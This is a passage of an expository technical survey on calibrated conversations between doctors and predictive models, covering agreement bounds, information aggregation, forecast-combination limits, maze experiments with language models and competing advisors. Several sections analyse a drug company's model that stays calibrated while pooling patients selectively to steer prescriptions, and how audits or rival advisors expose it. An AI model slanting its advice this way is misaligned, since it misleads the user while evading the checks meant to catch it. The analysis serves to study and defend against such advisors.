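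Aaronson proved the limit of 1/(ε²δ) messages in 2005 for two people who share a prior, report honestly and update perfectly. He tracked the average square of their forecasts. This average rises by more than ε²δ with each message until they agree, and it can't exceed 1. For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, a rise in this average is the same as a fall in squared error. He also showed that each message can be just "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an outsider with the same prior would forecast after hearing only the conversation. Using these shorter messages raises the limit by a constant factor.

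Aaronson's result guarantees that, in a single conversation, the two people will agree in time with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. The calibration result covers only a long series of cases, but it includes his as a special case. Perfect reasoners with a correct prior are conversation calibrated, and their conversations about separate cases are independent, so a limit that holds for most cases probably holds for the first one too. Aaronson's guarantee is stronger, but his method for imitating perfect reasoners takes time exponential in 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

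When people exchange forecasts, the number of messages they need can come close to the limit. In Aaronson's example, each person has a private list of coin tosses, and they forecast a quantity that depends on products of tosses from the two lists. Each forecast reveals one toss, which settles one disagreement and creates the next, so they need nearly 1/ε² messages. Two messages would be enough if each person instead sent a batch of tosses with gradually increasing random noise.

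Other problems are much easier. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε) is enough under a condition called rectangle substitutes, which roughly means that each party's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a related protocol in which the parties name the action they expect to be best, with utility guarantees that are proportional instead of additive. But this protocol can take arbitrarily many bits even in games of low complexity.

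Language models often converge within a few turns, though not always on the right answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two pairs of models discussed questions before a judge gave the final answer. GLM and Kimi often reached a correct consensus by the first turn, but they also ended in disagreement more often than Claude and GPT did. Claude and GPT converged more slowly and had more "agreement traps", where both models agree on a wrong answer. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and in the theorems the gain in accuracy comes from calibration.

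### Turning an existing model into a conversation partner

An ordinary predictive model gives one forecast per patient and cannot respond to a doctor. Collina and colleagues' conversion algorithm adds replies without retraining the model. It sends the model's original forecast in round 1. For later rounds, it sorts the doctor's possible forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 70%, and keeps a separate small forecaster for every combination of round and band. If the doctor says 64% in round 2, the forecaster for round 3 and the 60% to 70% band produces the reply.

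Each small forecaster keeps a running total of past errors for every forecast value on a grid. Suppose its past forecasts of 80% were too low by a total of 0.4, and those of 90% were too high by 0.3. The right answer seems to lie between them, so the forecaster sends either one. When the lab result arrives, the forecaster updates the total for whichever value was closer to the outcome:

- If the bacteria were susceptible, it updates the total for 90%. That forecast was 0.1 too low, so the excess shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2.
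- If they were resistant, it updates the total for 80%. That forecast was 0.8 too high, which turns a shortfall of 0.4 into an excess of 0.4.

Each update pushes a total back towards zero, and every total stays between −1 and 1. With a grid of about √T values, the forecasts over T cases differ from perfectly calibrated ones by at most 2√T + 1 in total. After 10,000 cases in one band, that is an average of at most about 0.02 per forecast. This bound holds whatever the outcomes are and whatever the doctor does, so the converted model can meet the condition with any partner.

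The system needs little storage. For 1,000 patients, the paper's settings give ten bands and about 30 grid values, so each of the model's rounds needs roughly 300 running totals. The system also has to record which forecasters it used for each patient so it can update them when the result arrives. The guarantee assumes every result comes in before the next conversation starts. Lab cultures take a few days, so a busy clinic would break this assumption.

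The algorithm uses the patient's data only in round 1. It computes each later reply by correcting the doctor's last number based on past outcomes, so the model's information about the patient can affect that reply only through the doctor's number. The algorithm guarantees that its replies are calibrated, but not that they reflect all the information the model has about the patient.

The version for preferred drugs works similarly. For each round, it runs a forecasting algorithm that keeps the forecasts unbiased for every pair of drugs the two parties might name. It then recommends the drug that is best according to the doctor's utility under that forecast.

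### More outcomes and more parties

If the doctor wants to know which of d bacteria is responsible, each party can send d probabilities, and each probability has to be conversation calibrated separately. The parties agree when their probabilities for each bacterium differ by less than ε. The total squared error can now reach d, so the limit becomes d/(ε²δ) rounds, or 5,000 for five bacteria when ε and δ are both 0.1.

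That figure allows for any number of the events to happen together. If exactly one bacterium is responsible, the total squared error of calibrated forecasts is at most 1, because a forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is no larger than p, and the average probabilities add up to 1. So once a party has sent calibrated forecasts, there can be at most about 1,000 more rounds, however many bacteria are possible. The limit for preferred drugs doesn't depend on the number of outcomes either, although the number of cases needed does.

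A nurse or a second model can also join the conversation. One party acts as the hub, and its forecasts must be calibrated against each other party's latest forecast separately. The other parties need to be calibrated only against the hub. Once they are all within ε/2 of the hub, they are within ε of one another. The converted model can be the hub, so adding parties doesn't add conditions for the doctor to meet.

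For n parties, the paper states a limit of 2n/(ε²δ) messages, but its proof supports only a weaker limit of 4n²/(ε²δ). The proof shows that the error falls by at least ε²δ/(4n) each time all n parties have spoken. For three parties and ε²δ = 0.001, the limit is therefore 36,000 messages instead of 6,000. Aaronson's limit for perfect reasoners who talk through a hub grows only in proportion to n.

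### What the doctor has to do

The doctor's replies must be conversation calibrated, but the doctor does not need a prior, knowledge of probability theory or any idea of how the model works. Experiments are needed to find out whether real doctors come close to this calibration.

If the doctor fails this condition, the model's replies remain calibrated, but the conversation can end in a worse forecast than the model's first one. Suppose the model starts with the calibrated forecasts of 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% from the earlier record of 100 patients, which have an average squared error of 0.179. The doctor replies 50% every time. For the 20 patients whose first forecast is 50%, the conversation ends with that reply. For the other 80, the converted model receives only the doctor's 50%, and over time it learns to answer about 56%, the overall frequency in this group, which is within 10 points of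 50% and so counts as agreement.

They agree quickly, but the average squared error has risen to about 0.247. The doctor now gives everyone the standard drug and earns 60 units instead of the 69 available from the model's first forecasts. The hospital can detect this by comparing the errors of the model's first forecasts and the final forecasts. If the final ones are worse, doctors should use the first forecast until someone has corrected the replies, for example by replacing each one with the frequency observed after similar exchanges.

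Agreement does not guarantee that the decision uses both parties' information. If a doctor only repeats the model's forecast, the two agree at once, and the doctor is calibrated if the model is. The theorem holds, but the decision uses nothing that the doctor noticed.

### When the advisor has a different utility

When the doctor and the model exchange forecasts, the proof requires only that their messages be calibrated and doesn't depend on anyone's utility. A drug company's model that passes the conversation calibration test therefore gives the same guarantees on length and accuracy as a model aligned with the doctor. With exact calibration, the doctor's utility also cannot fall from one message to the next. Among cases with the same two consecutive forecasts, the second forecast equals the true frequency of the outcome, so the best response to it gives the doctor at least as much utility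 over those cases as the best response to the first, whatever the doctor's utilities are.

The company's model can still be selectively vague. If it pools the patients at 50% and 70% under a forecast of 62%, as before, a doctor who can't tell them apart will also say 62%. The conversation will then end in agreement, and every message will pass the test.

The version in which the parties exchange preferred drugs depends much more on alignment, because its proof assumes that both choose drugs by the doctor's utility. If the company's model uses its own utility instead, the doctor's half of the argument still holds. A calibrated doctor names a drug that is at least as good on average as the model's last suggestion, and better by at least ε wherever they disagree by that much. This is true whatever utility the model uses, because the doctor only has to know what tends to happen after each of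 its suggestions.

The argument fails for the model's rounds, because the model's new suggestion may be worse for the doctor than the drug the doctor has just named. The doctor's utility can then fall in those rounds, so the limit on the number of rounds no longer follows.

The conversation can get stuck when patients have a 50% chance of susceptible bacteria. The standard drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the company's drug 0.5. Under the model's utility, the standard drug is worth 0.4 and the company's drug 0.5. Both differences exceed the tolerance of 0.05, so neither accepts the other's choice, even though their forecasts are identical. The doctor gains 0.1 by naming the standard drug, the model names the company's drug again in the next round, and they can repeat this exchange forever.

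A small enough difference in goals only slows the conversation down. Let η again be the largest difference between the two utilities. If the model insists on a different drug only when it expects to gain at least ε by its own utility, the doctor's utility changes by at least ε − 2η in that round. The doctor's own reply adds at least ε, so the two rounds add at least 2(ε − η). The conversation is then limited to about 1/((ε − η)δ) rounds, provided the doctor prescribes their own last choice whenever the model accepts it. With ε and δ at 0.1, a difference of 0.02 raises the limit from 100 to 125. For the company's model, this argument gives no limit, because the smallest possible η is 0.1, which equals ε.

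An audit can replace the assumption about the model's motives. For each pair of drugs, the hospital checks whether patients would have done better on average with the doctor's last choice than with the model's reply. If this isn't so for any pair, the doctor's utility doesn't fall in the model's rounds, whatever utility the model uses. Only the doctor's rounds are then sure to raise it, so if the doctor decides when to stop, the limit doubles to 2/(εδ), or 200 rounds. The company's model fails this test for the patients at 50%, because each of its replies loses 0.1.

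Checking the forecasts behind the recommendations for bias is not enough, because the company's model could forecast perfectly and still recommend the company's drug to patients at 50%. The hospital can avoid this by asking the model only for forecasts and having its own software choose the best drug using the doctor's utilities. Any slant must then appear in the forecasts, and an audit of them can detect every kind except vagueness.

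In their later work on competing advisors, Collina and colleagues no longer assume a shared utility. Each AI commits in advance to a conversation rule, and the user chooses the action according to their own utility.

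## Getting the benefit of both parties' information

A doctor and a model can both be calibrated and agree with each other, yet still make poor use of their combined information. Suppose half of all patients have a positive blood test in their record. Half of all patients, regardless of test result, also have a skin sign that only the doctor notices. The bacteria are susceptible exactly when a patient has one of these features but not both (exclusive-or).

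| Blood test | Skin sign | Patients | Susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Present | 25 | 0 |
| Positive | Absent | 25 | 25 |
| Negative | Present | 25 | 25 |
| Negative | Absent | 25 | 0 |

The model has only the test result. Half of the patients with each result have susceptible bacteria, so it forecasts 50% for everyone. The doctor has only the skin sign and also forecasts 50% for everyone. They agree in the first exchange, and their forecasts stay calibrated even when the cases are split by the other party's forecast. The doctor gives everyone the standard drug and earns 60 units. Someone with both facts would know which patients have susceptible bacteria, and would earn 50 units from those patients and 30 from the rest, for a total of 80.

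In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use an exclusive-or example to distinguish agreement from information aggregation, which means reaching a decision about as good as one made by someone who saw both parties' information. They trace the distinction to the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982).

This failure depends on an exact balance. If 60% of patients had the skin sign, the model would forecast 40% after a positive test and 60% after a negative one. A doctor who had learned from past cases what tends to follow each forecast could then reply with 0% or 100% and be right every time. In the balanced case, the doctor can't learn the test result from the forecast, because the result is informative only when combined with the skin sign and so doesn't change the forecast.

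### When agreement is as good as pooling the data

Collina and colleagues work out when a conversation does make full use of both parties' data. Nobody can promise to find every pattern in the pooled data, so they fix a class of joint rules, which use both parties' data, and compare the final forecasts with whichever rule in the class turns out to have the lowest squared error. One such class is the linear rules, which add a weighted score from the patient's record to a weighted score from the doctor's observations. The *regret* is the squared error of the final forecasts minus that of the best rule in the class.

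Each party also has its own class of rules, which use only its own data. The *weak-learning condition* requires that, for any population of cases, whenever some joint rule beats the best constant forecast by γ, a rule in one party's class beats that forecast by at least w(γ). Here w is a function that is positive whenever γ is. Since w(γ) can be much smaller than γ, the single-party rule may be much worse than the joint one.

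Exclusive-or breaks this condition. A joint rule has an error of 0 and the constant forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25, so γ is 0.25, but neither party alone can improve on the constant. Suppose instead that the effects of the two facts add. A positive test raises the chance of susceptibility from 50% by 9 percentage points and a negative one lowers it by 9, and the presence or absence of the skin sign does the same. The four kinds of patient then have chances of 68%, 50%, 50% and 32%. The joint rule improves on the constant by 0.0162, and a rule using either fact alone improves on it by 0.0081.

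Collina and colleagues prove that linear rules always satisfy the condition, with

w(γ) = γ²/(16C²)

where C, which must be at least 1/2, limits how far either party's score can move the forecast. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the joint rule improves on the constant by γ, its forecasts must have a covariance of at least γ/2 with the outcome.
2. The joint rule is a sum of two scores, so at least one of the scores has a covariance of at least γ/4.
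3. Shrinking that score by a factor of γ/(4C²) and adding it to the average outcome gives a single-party rule that improves on the constant by at least γ²/(16C²).

The square makes the guarantee weak when γ is small, but they show that no better guarantee is possible for linear rules. Suppose the doctor and the model each have a measurement that mostly reflects the same irrelevant factor, such as how recently the patient exercised. Either measurement alone predicts almost nothing, but subtracting one from the other removes the irrelevant factor and leaves the useful signal. A joint rule needs larger weights when the signal is fainter, so the theorem has to limit the weights.

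### What each party has to do

Calibration is not enough for this result, because a party can be calibrated while ignoring most of its data. The theorem therefore requires each party to have no *conversation swap regret*. Take all the cases in which the other party said v′ and this party replied v. For every rule h in this party's own class, with x for the party's data, the condition is:

average of (v − y)² ≤ average of (h(x) − y)²

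So within each group, no rule in the class would have been more accurate than the forecast the party sent. Because the classes include constant forecasts, a party that meets this condition is also conversation calibrated.

The condition can expose the selective vagueness that calibration tests miss. For instance, the company's model gave 62% to patients whose true chances were 50% or 70%. If the class contains a rule that tells these two groups apart, using it would have reduced the squared error by about 0.01 per patient given 62%. The model then has swap regret, whatever the company wants the doctor to prescribe. Like the earlier comparison with a reference model, this check requires the model's inputs as well as the messages and outcomes.

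Together, these two conditions ensure that no joint rule is more accurate than the final forecast across the cases that received that forecast. If a joint rule were more accurate in those cases, the weak-learning condition would give one of the parties a more accurate rule of its own. But neither party can have such a rule when the same set of final forecasts has no swap regret for either of them.

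With approximate conditions, the bound is:

regret per case ≤ 2·w⁻¹(s) + 3d

Here w⁻¹ is the inverse of w. The bound applies to forecasts that are an average distance d from other forecasts whose swap regret per case is s. For linear rules with C = 1/2 and d = 0, the right-hand side is 4√s. To guarantee a squared error within 0.05 of the best joint rule's, s must be below about 0.00016.

The conversation has to produce forecasts that meet the condition for both parties at once. Forecasts from a single round nearly do if the doctor's reply matches the model's last forecast for nearly every patient. But conversations about different patients may reach agreement in different rounds, and forecasts combined across rounds might not meet the condition. Collina and colleagues therefore run every conversation for the same number of rounds, K, even after the parties agree. Apart from a term for imperfect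 calibration, there must then be a round in which the forecast moves by ε or more for at most a fraction 1/(2Kε²) of patients. With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 10 percentage points, that is 5%. Later rounds can't raise the squared error by much, so the last forecast is nearly as good as the one from that round.

The number of cases needed is again far more than any hospital could supply. For linear rules and the paper's choice of K, the total regret over T cases grows roughly as T^(55/56), so the regret per case shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/56). Ignoring logarithms, halving the regret per case takes 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) times as many cases. This rate holds even if an adversary chooses the patients and outcomes. For cases drawn at random from a fixed population, Collina and colleagues give a simpler method that converges much faster, in which each party repeatedly fits regressions to its own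 past data. Two hospital departments with different kinds of scan could use it directly. A doctor would have to match the best regression by judgement, which isn't guaranteed.

Earlier work showed that when perfect reasoners share a correct prior, their agreement uses all of their information only if the prior meets a condition called information substitutes. Collina and colleagues show that, whatever the prior, such reasoners who agree are at least about as accurate as the best linear rule on their pooled data. This guarantee also covers exclusive-or, but it is useless there because the best linear rule always forecasts 50%.

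When the parties name drugs instead of giving forecasts, the weak-learning condition requires that whenever a joint policy beats the best fixed action, one party also has a policy of its own that beats that action. This condition can fail even when the effects of the two facts add up. In the example with shifts of 9 points, the test alone gives chances of 59% or 41%, and so does the skin sign. Both are below the doctor's threshold of 60%, so each party recommends the standard drug for everyone and the doctor earns 60 units. With both facts, the doctor would give the company's drug to the 25 patients whose chance is 68% and earn 62 units. If the model had sent its forecast of 59%, the doctor could have replied with 68% or 50% and found those 25 patients.

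### Why a fixed formula for combining forecasts fails

If a hospital skips the conversation and uses a formula to combine one forecast from each party, it can lose information. Collina and colleagues show that this can happen even when linear rules give the best possible forecasts for each party and for the pooled data. In their example, no function of the two separate forecasts is nearly as accurate as the best forecast from the pooled data.

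A formula can also do worse than either party alone. In the following record, the model and the doctor are both calibrated. For each of them, 45 of the 50 patients given a 90% forecast have susceptible bacteria, as do 20 of the 50 given a 40% forecast.

| Model's forecast | Doctor's forecast | Patients | Susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
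| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

Suppose each party predicts "susceptible" whenever its forecast is above 50%. Each is correct for 75 patients. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65% for the ten patients on whom they disagree, which leads to the wrong prediction for all ten. The average is therefore correct for only 70 patients. The doctor's utility also falls, from 75 units with either party's forecasts to 72 with the average.

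Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated forecasts into a yes-or-no prediction. They prove that any such rule that is never less accurate than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident party are therefore each less accurate than the least accurate party in some populations.

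The proof uses the fact that calibration does not determine how often the event happens after a particular pair of forecasts. A rule that doesn't always follow the model contradicts it for some pair of forecasts. Peng and colleagues construct a population in which the rule is wrong for that pair, while both parties remain calibrated overall. They do the same for the doctor and mix the two populations, so that the rule does worse than both the doctor and the model.

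The one exception is a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. A calibrated party is always right when it makes such a forecast, so the rule can safely follow it. A hospital could therefore let the doctor decide by default and have the model override only when it is certain. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it could be badly wrong in the cases where the doctor disagrees.

The theorem also depends on how success is measured. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging never does worse than the worst party. In the record above, averaging lowers the squared error from 0.165 to 0.159, even though it leads to more wrong predictions.

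Joint data can solve the problem. With the table, the hospital would predict "resistant" whenever the parties disagree and would be right for 80 patients, raising the doctor's utility to 78 units. A conversation-calibrated doctor learns the same thing from past outcomes, and so replies 0% when the model predicts 90% and the doctor would otherwise have said 40%. Peng and colleagues identify independent errors as another solution. Such errors are why majority votes can work well in a large jury, but a doctor and a model that rely on the same record are unlikely to make them.

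### What learned combinations lose

Even a formula fitted to joint data can only use what each party reports. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which the AI gives probabilities and the person gives a single answer. The researchers assume that each party is calibrated for its own way of grouping cases, and ask whether the combined forecast stays calibrated within those groups.

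Two methods combine the AI's probabilities with the person's answers. One trains a new model on both. The other records how often the person gives each answer for each true outcome, then updates the AI's probabilities with Bayes' rule. Under fairly general conditions, both methods can preserve calibration for the AI's groups but not for the person's. A doctor who answers "susceptible" may privately put the chance at 90% for one patient and 60% for another, but the combined forecast can't separate them because it uses only the answer. In simulations of the first method, the expected calibration error was zero for the AI's groups. For the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the two parties' information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent.

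Applying Bayes' rule can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI forecasts a 70% chance of "susceptible", and the doctor, who is right 70% of the time whichever outcome is true, also answers "susceptible". If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or a chance of about 84%. If the doctor read the same record and drew the same conclusion, the chance is still 70%.

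Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method on about 29,000 image classifications by 145 people, varying how extreme an image classifier's probabilities were. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined forecasts, and combined accuracy was highest when the classifier's calibration error was 0.22. In a second test, with skin-lesion images and simulated people, the best-calibrated version did give the best combined forecasts when the person had only the patient's age, sex and lesion site, which the classifier lacked. So the method is better suited to a doctor who contributes different information than to one who gives a second opinion on the same image.

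The hospital could instead delegate each case to whichever party is more likely to be right. This keeps each party's forecasts intact, but Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule assigning the cases is optimal only if it can identify where each party does better. That becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more specific. For example, suppose a group of patients look identical in the record, but half have a visible sign. The AI is right for 80% of the group. The doctor is right for 95% of the patients with the sign and 55% of those without it, which averages 75%, so a rule that uses only the record sends every case to the AI. Sending the patients with the sign to the doctor would raise accuracy to 87.5%. Because the doctor can see the sign, it may be better to let the doctor decide when to take over.

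### Why probabilities can carry more than actions

Shi and colleagues use an example called *chained parity* to show how much a conversation can lose when the parties name only actions. There are three clues, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the doctor's terms, the model has the first and third clues, and the doctor has the second. The chance of susceptibility is:

1/2 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

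The doctor's clue is useless without the first clue, much as in exclusive-or. But the first clue affects the chance by itself, so the model's opening forecast reveals it. The table shows the forecasts when the first clue is +1. When it is −1, each forecast is 100% minus the one shown.

| Second clue | Third clue | Round 1, model | Round 2, doctor | Round 3, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 85% | 95% |
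| +1 | −1 | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| −1 | +1 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| −1 | −1 | 70% | 55% | 65% |

The listener can infer from each forecast which clues led to it, so the last forecast uses all three clues. In each round, the average squared error falls by the square of the new clue's weight, from 0.25 with no clues to 0.21, 0.1875 and 0.1775. The argument holds only if different combinations of clues lead to different forecasts, or if the parties also take earlier messages into account.

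Suppose each party only names the more likely outcome. The model opens with "susceptible". The doctor's forecast would be 85% or 55%, so the doctor replies "susceptible" either way, which reveals nothing about the second clue. In round 3 the model still puts the chance at 70% and repeats its answer, and further rounds don't change this. When the second clue is −1 and the third is +1, the true chance is 45%, so "susceptible" is the less likely outcome. This happens in a quarter of all cases.

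The loss in accuracy is smaller than that figure suggests, because the wrong decisions occur in cases where the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Predictions are correct 72.5% of the time when the parties exchange probabilities and 70% when they exchange actions. The result also depends on the decision. With the doctor's usual threshold of 60%, forecasts of 85% and 55% lead to different drugs, so the doctor's recommendation would reveal the second clue and the two would reach the right choice.

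Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them. Suppose both parties are underconfident and halve every forecast's distance from 50%. The doctor then reports 67.5% instead of 85%. A model that expects either 85% or 55% will take this for 55%, the closer of the two, and draw the wrong conclusion about the second clue. Under Shi and colleagues' assumptions, this error occurs in half of all cases.

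A second predictor can correct such biases by forecasting the outcome from a speaker's report and the message before it. Shi and colleagues' post-hoc calibration algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to fit one such predictor for each round, and sends the predictor's output in place of the raw forecast. The algorithm has to correct the rounds in order because each speaker replies to the previous corrected message.

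### Tests with agents in mazes

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on six-by-six mazes, each with a single correct path. Two agents each saw a different half of the cells. They exchanged messages for four rounds and then made a move together, and one wrong move ended the attempt.

The first experiments used small neural networks trained for the task. Exchanging probabilities improved the success rate steadily over the four rounds, while exchanging moves did not. In one difficult position, the first agent slightly favoured moving right, which was wrong. The second replied with an 89% chance that down was correct, and the first then raised this to 99%. When the researchers made the messages overconfident or underconfident and pulled them towards the previous speaker's forecast, success fell from round to round. Correcting each message in light of the previous one recovered nearly all of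 the loss.

They then tested four pretrained language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. They fitted the corrections on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others, with ten runs of each.

| Message | How the agents produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | The model wrote a probability for each move | Slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini, and similar or worse for the other three |
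| Sampled probabilities | The model answered ten times, and the message gave the share of answers for each move | Better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini and about the same for GPT-5.4-nano, the only two models tested |
| Corrected probabilities | The algorithm adjusted the stated probabilities | At least double the success rate of stated probabilities after four rounds, for all four models |

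For GPT-4.1-mini, sampling worked about as well as correction but required ten answers for each message instead of one. For GPT-5.4-nano, correction worked better, and the sampled probabilities were often badly overconfident.

Some of the improvement came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a naive rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction, so most of that model's gain may have come from learning that up and left were rarely correct. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the naive rule after several rounds. The doubled success rates are therefore only partial evidence that agents can use each other's finer degrees of confidence.

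Longer messages didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano almost never completed a maze when they received the other agent's full written response. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so the hard part was combining two partial views. Even with corrected probabilities, the language models did far worse than the small networks trained on mazes.

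All the agents in these tests shared the goal of finding the right move, and none of them was human. A drug company that profits from certain prescriptions could change its model's reports after the hospital fits a correction, and the correction would then stop working.

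## Using several advisors whose biases differ

An advisor with a stake in the decision can pass a calibration test and still withhold what the doctor most needs to know. If a rival company also supplies a model, that company may profit from revealing what the first advisor hides. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues work out when the doctor does as well with competing advisors as with a perfectly aligned one.

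### Two companies with opposite biases

The company from the earlier examples is now company A, and its drug is drug A. Suppose a rival, company B, makes the standard drug, drug B. Company A's utility equals the doctor's utility plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes drug A, and the doctor's utility minus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes drug B. Company B's bias is the reverse.

| Whose utility | Drug A, susceptible | Drug A, resistant | Drug B |
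|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Company A | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Company B | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Each company prefers its own drug for every patient, whatever the lab finds. Yet the doctor's utility is exactly the average of the two companies' utilities.

In the earlier record of 100 patients, 30 have a 20% chance of susceptible bacteria, 20 have a 50% chance, 30 have 70% and 20 have 90%. Both models have access to these chances. If company B's model were the only advisor, it would forecast 55% for everyone. That is below the doctor's threshold of 60%, so every patient would get drug B and the doctor would earn 60 units. If company A's model were the only advisor, it would pool the 70 patients at 50% or more with 17 of the patients at 20%, and forecast about 60.2% for all 87. The doctor would give them drug A and earn 60.2 units.

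Either model alone is therefore almost useless to the doctor, even though its forecasts are calibrated. This is typical of a lone advisor with a one-sided interest. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an advisor that wants the user to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible. If the true answers are statistically independent, the advisor's best strategy leaves the user no better off than with no advice. If the answers are related, the user's score can rise by at most half.

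The next table shows what happens when the doctor consults both models.

| What the models do | Patients given drug A | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives any information | 0 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| A's model slants its forecasts, B's gives no information | 87 | 60.2 | 89.8 | 30.6 |
| At least one model forecasts truthfully | 50 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

In every row, the companies' totals add up to twice the doctor's, so anything that raises the doctor's total must benefit at least one company. If neither model gives any information, company A gains 49 units by making its model truthful. If A's model slants its forecasts, company B gains 38.4 units by making its own model truthful.

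Once both models are truthful, neither company can change the doctor's choices by altering its own model, so neither has a reason to. This holds only if both models are truthful. If only company B's model were truthful, company B could raise its total from 69 to 100 by having its model report nothing again.

### The general result

Collina and colleagues analyse a game in which the companies move first and the user responds. In the doctor's case it goes as follows.

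1. Each company commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its model replies at every point in a conversation, given the model's data. In practice, the company trains a model and releases it.
2. The doctor learns all the rules, then decides how to question the models and how to choose a drug from their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor observes some facts about the patient, and the models observe others. All the models have the same data.
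4. The doctor has a separate conversation with each model, works out the probabilities correctly and prescribes the best drug.
5. Every company gets its utility from the drug prescribed, even if the doctor ignored its model.

The theorems guarantee the doctor a minimum utility in every *Nash equilibrium* of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of conversation rules, one for each company, from which no company could gain by changing only its own rule.

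The main condition is that the doctor's utility lies in or near the *convex hull* of the companies' utilities. The convex hull of a set of points is everything that can be made by taking weighted averages of them, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle. Here each "point" is a full table of one company's utilities. Write V₁ to V_k for these utilities and U for the doctor's. The condition is that some weights w₁ to w_k and some constant c satisfy

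|w₁V₁(a, y) + … + w_kV_k(a, y) + c − U(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and outcome y. In the example, both weights are 1/2, and c and ε are zero. The companies' stakes don't have to be equal. If company B's bias were only 0.2, weights of 1/3 for company A and 2/3 for company B would cancel the two biases. Nobody has to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

The proof generalises the argument from the table. Let U* be the doctor's expected utility with a perfectly aligned advisor. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor gets less than U*, and consider what would happen if one company switched to the rule that an aligned advisor would use. The doctor could ignore the other models, so the switch would give the doctor at least U*. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching:

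E[Vᵢ after the switch] ≤ E[Vᵢ in equilibrium], for every company i

Multiplying each inequality by that company's weight and adding them up gives the same inequality for the weighted average. The weighted average differs from the doctor's utility by a constant and an error of at most ε, so

U* − ε ≤ E[U in equilibrium] + ε

The doctor's equilibrium utility is therefore at least U* − 2ε. For example, if the doctor's utility function is 0.05 away from the hull, the doctor gets at most 0.1 less utility per patient than with a perfectly aligned advisor.

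Adding up the inequalities works only if the same combinations of actions and outcomes follow with the same probabilities, whichever company switches to the aligned rule. The paper calls this the *identical induced distribution condition*. It holds if the aligned rule always tells the doctor enough to identify the best drug given everyone's information, since the doctor then prescribes that drug whoever supplied the information. A model that can pass on all its data meets this requirement. The condition can fail if messages are so short that the doctor learns only part of the answer and fills the gap using the other models' messages, which depend on which company switched.

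### Weaker assumptions about the doctor

Two other versions of the result make weaker assumptions about the doctor or the models' messages. In one, the doctor honestly reports the expected utility of each drug in every round, without planning a questioning strategy. Under a rule called *quantal response*, the doctor then picks drug a with probability proportional to exp(λμ(a)), where μ(a) is the drug's expected utility. With λ = 20 and expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the doctor picks the better drug 88% of the time. With |A| possible actions, the randomness lowers expected utility by at most ln|A|/λ, which is about 0.035 for two drugs and λ = 20.

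The randomness in quantal response makes the proof more robust because similar beliefs lead to similar choices. By contrast, a doctor who always picks the drug that seems best can change drugs after a tiny change in beliefs, so which company provided the information may matter a great deal. If an aligned advisor would bring the doctor's estimates to within e of the correct values, the results of different companies' switches differ by at most exp(4λe) − 1, and the guarantee falls by that amount.

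That term can be large. To keep it below 0.05 with λ = 20, the doctor's estimates must be accurate to about 0.0006. The paper shows that an honest conversation can reach this accuracy if the parties' pieces of information are substitutes, but for two drugs its formula gives more than 10²⁷ rounds. The guarantee is more useful when a model can pass on its data directly.

In the other version, which the paper calls the *Best-AI Selection Game*, the doctor evaluates all the models in advance and then uses only the best one. This guarantees the doctor at least U* − 2ε without the identical induced distribution condition. If any company adopted the aligned rule, the doctor would choose its model and ignore the others, so the result couldn't depend on which company it was. U* is what the doctor could achieve with an aligned advisor limited to the available messages, which may be less than the doctor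 could achieve with all the data.

With the two drug companies, selection leads to a bidding war. Suppose the hospital is using company A's slanted model, which earns the doctor 60.2 units. Company B could offer a model that truthfully identifies one of the patients at 90% and lumps the rest together. The doctor would switch because this model earns 60.3 units, and company B's total would rise from 30.6 to 99.5. Company A could then win the doctor back by pooling 86 patients instead of 87, which would earn the doctor 60.6 units. The bidding can't settle until the doctor earns 69 units.

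### How close mixtures of AI preferences come to human ones

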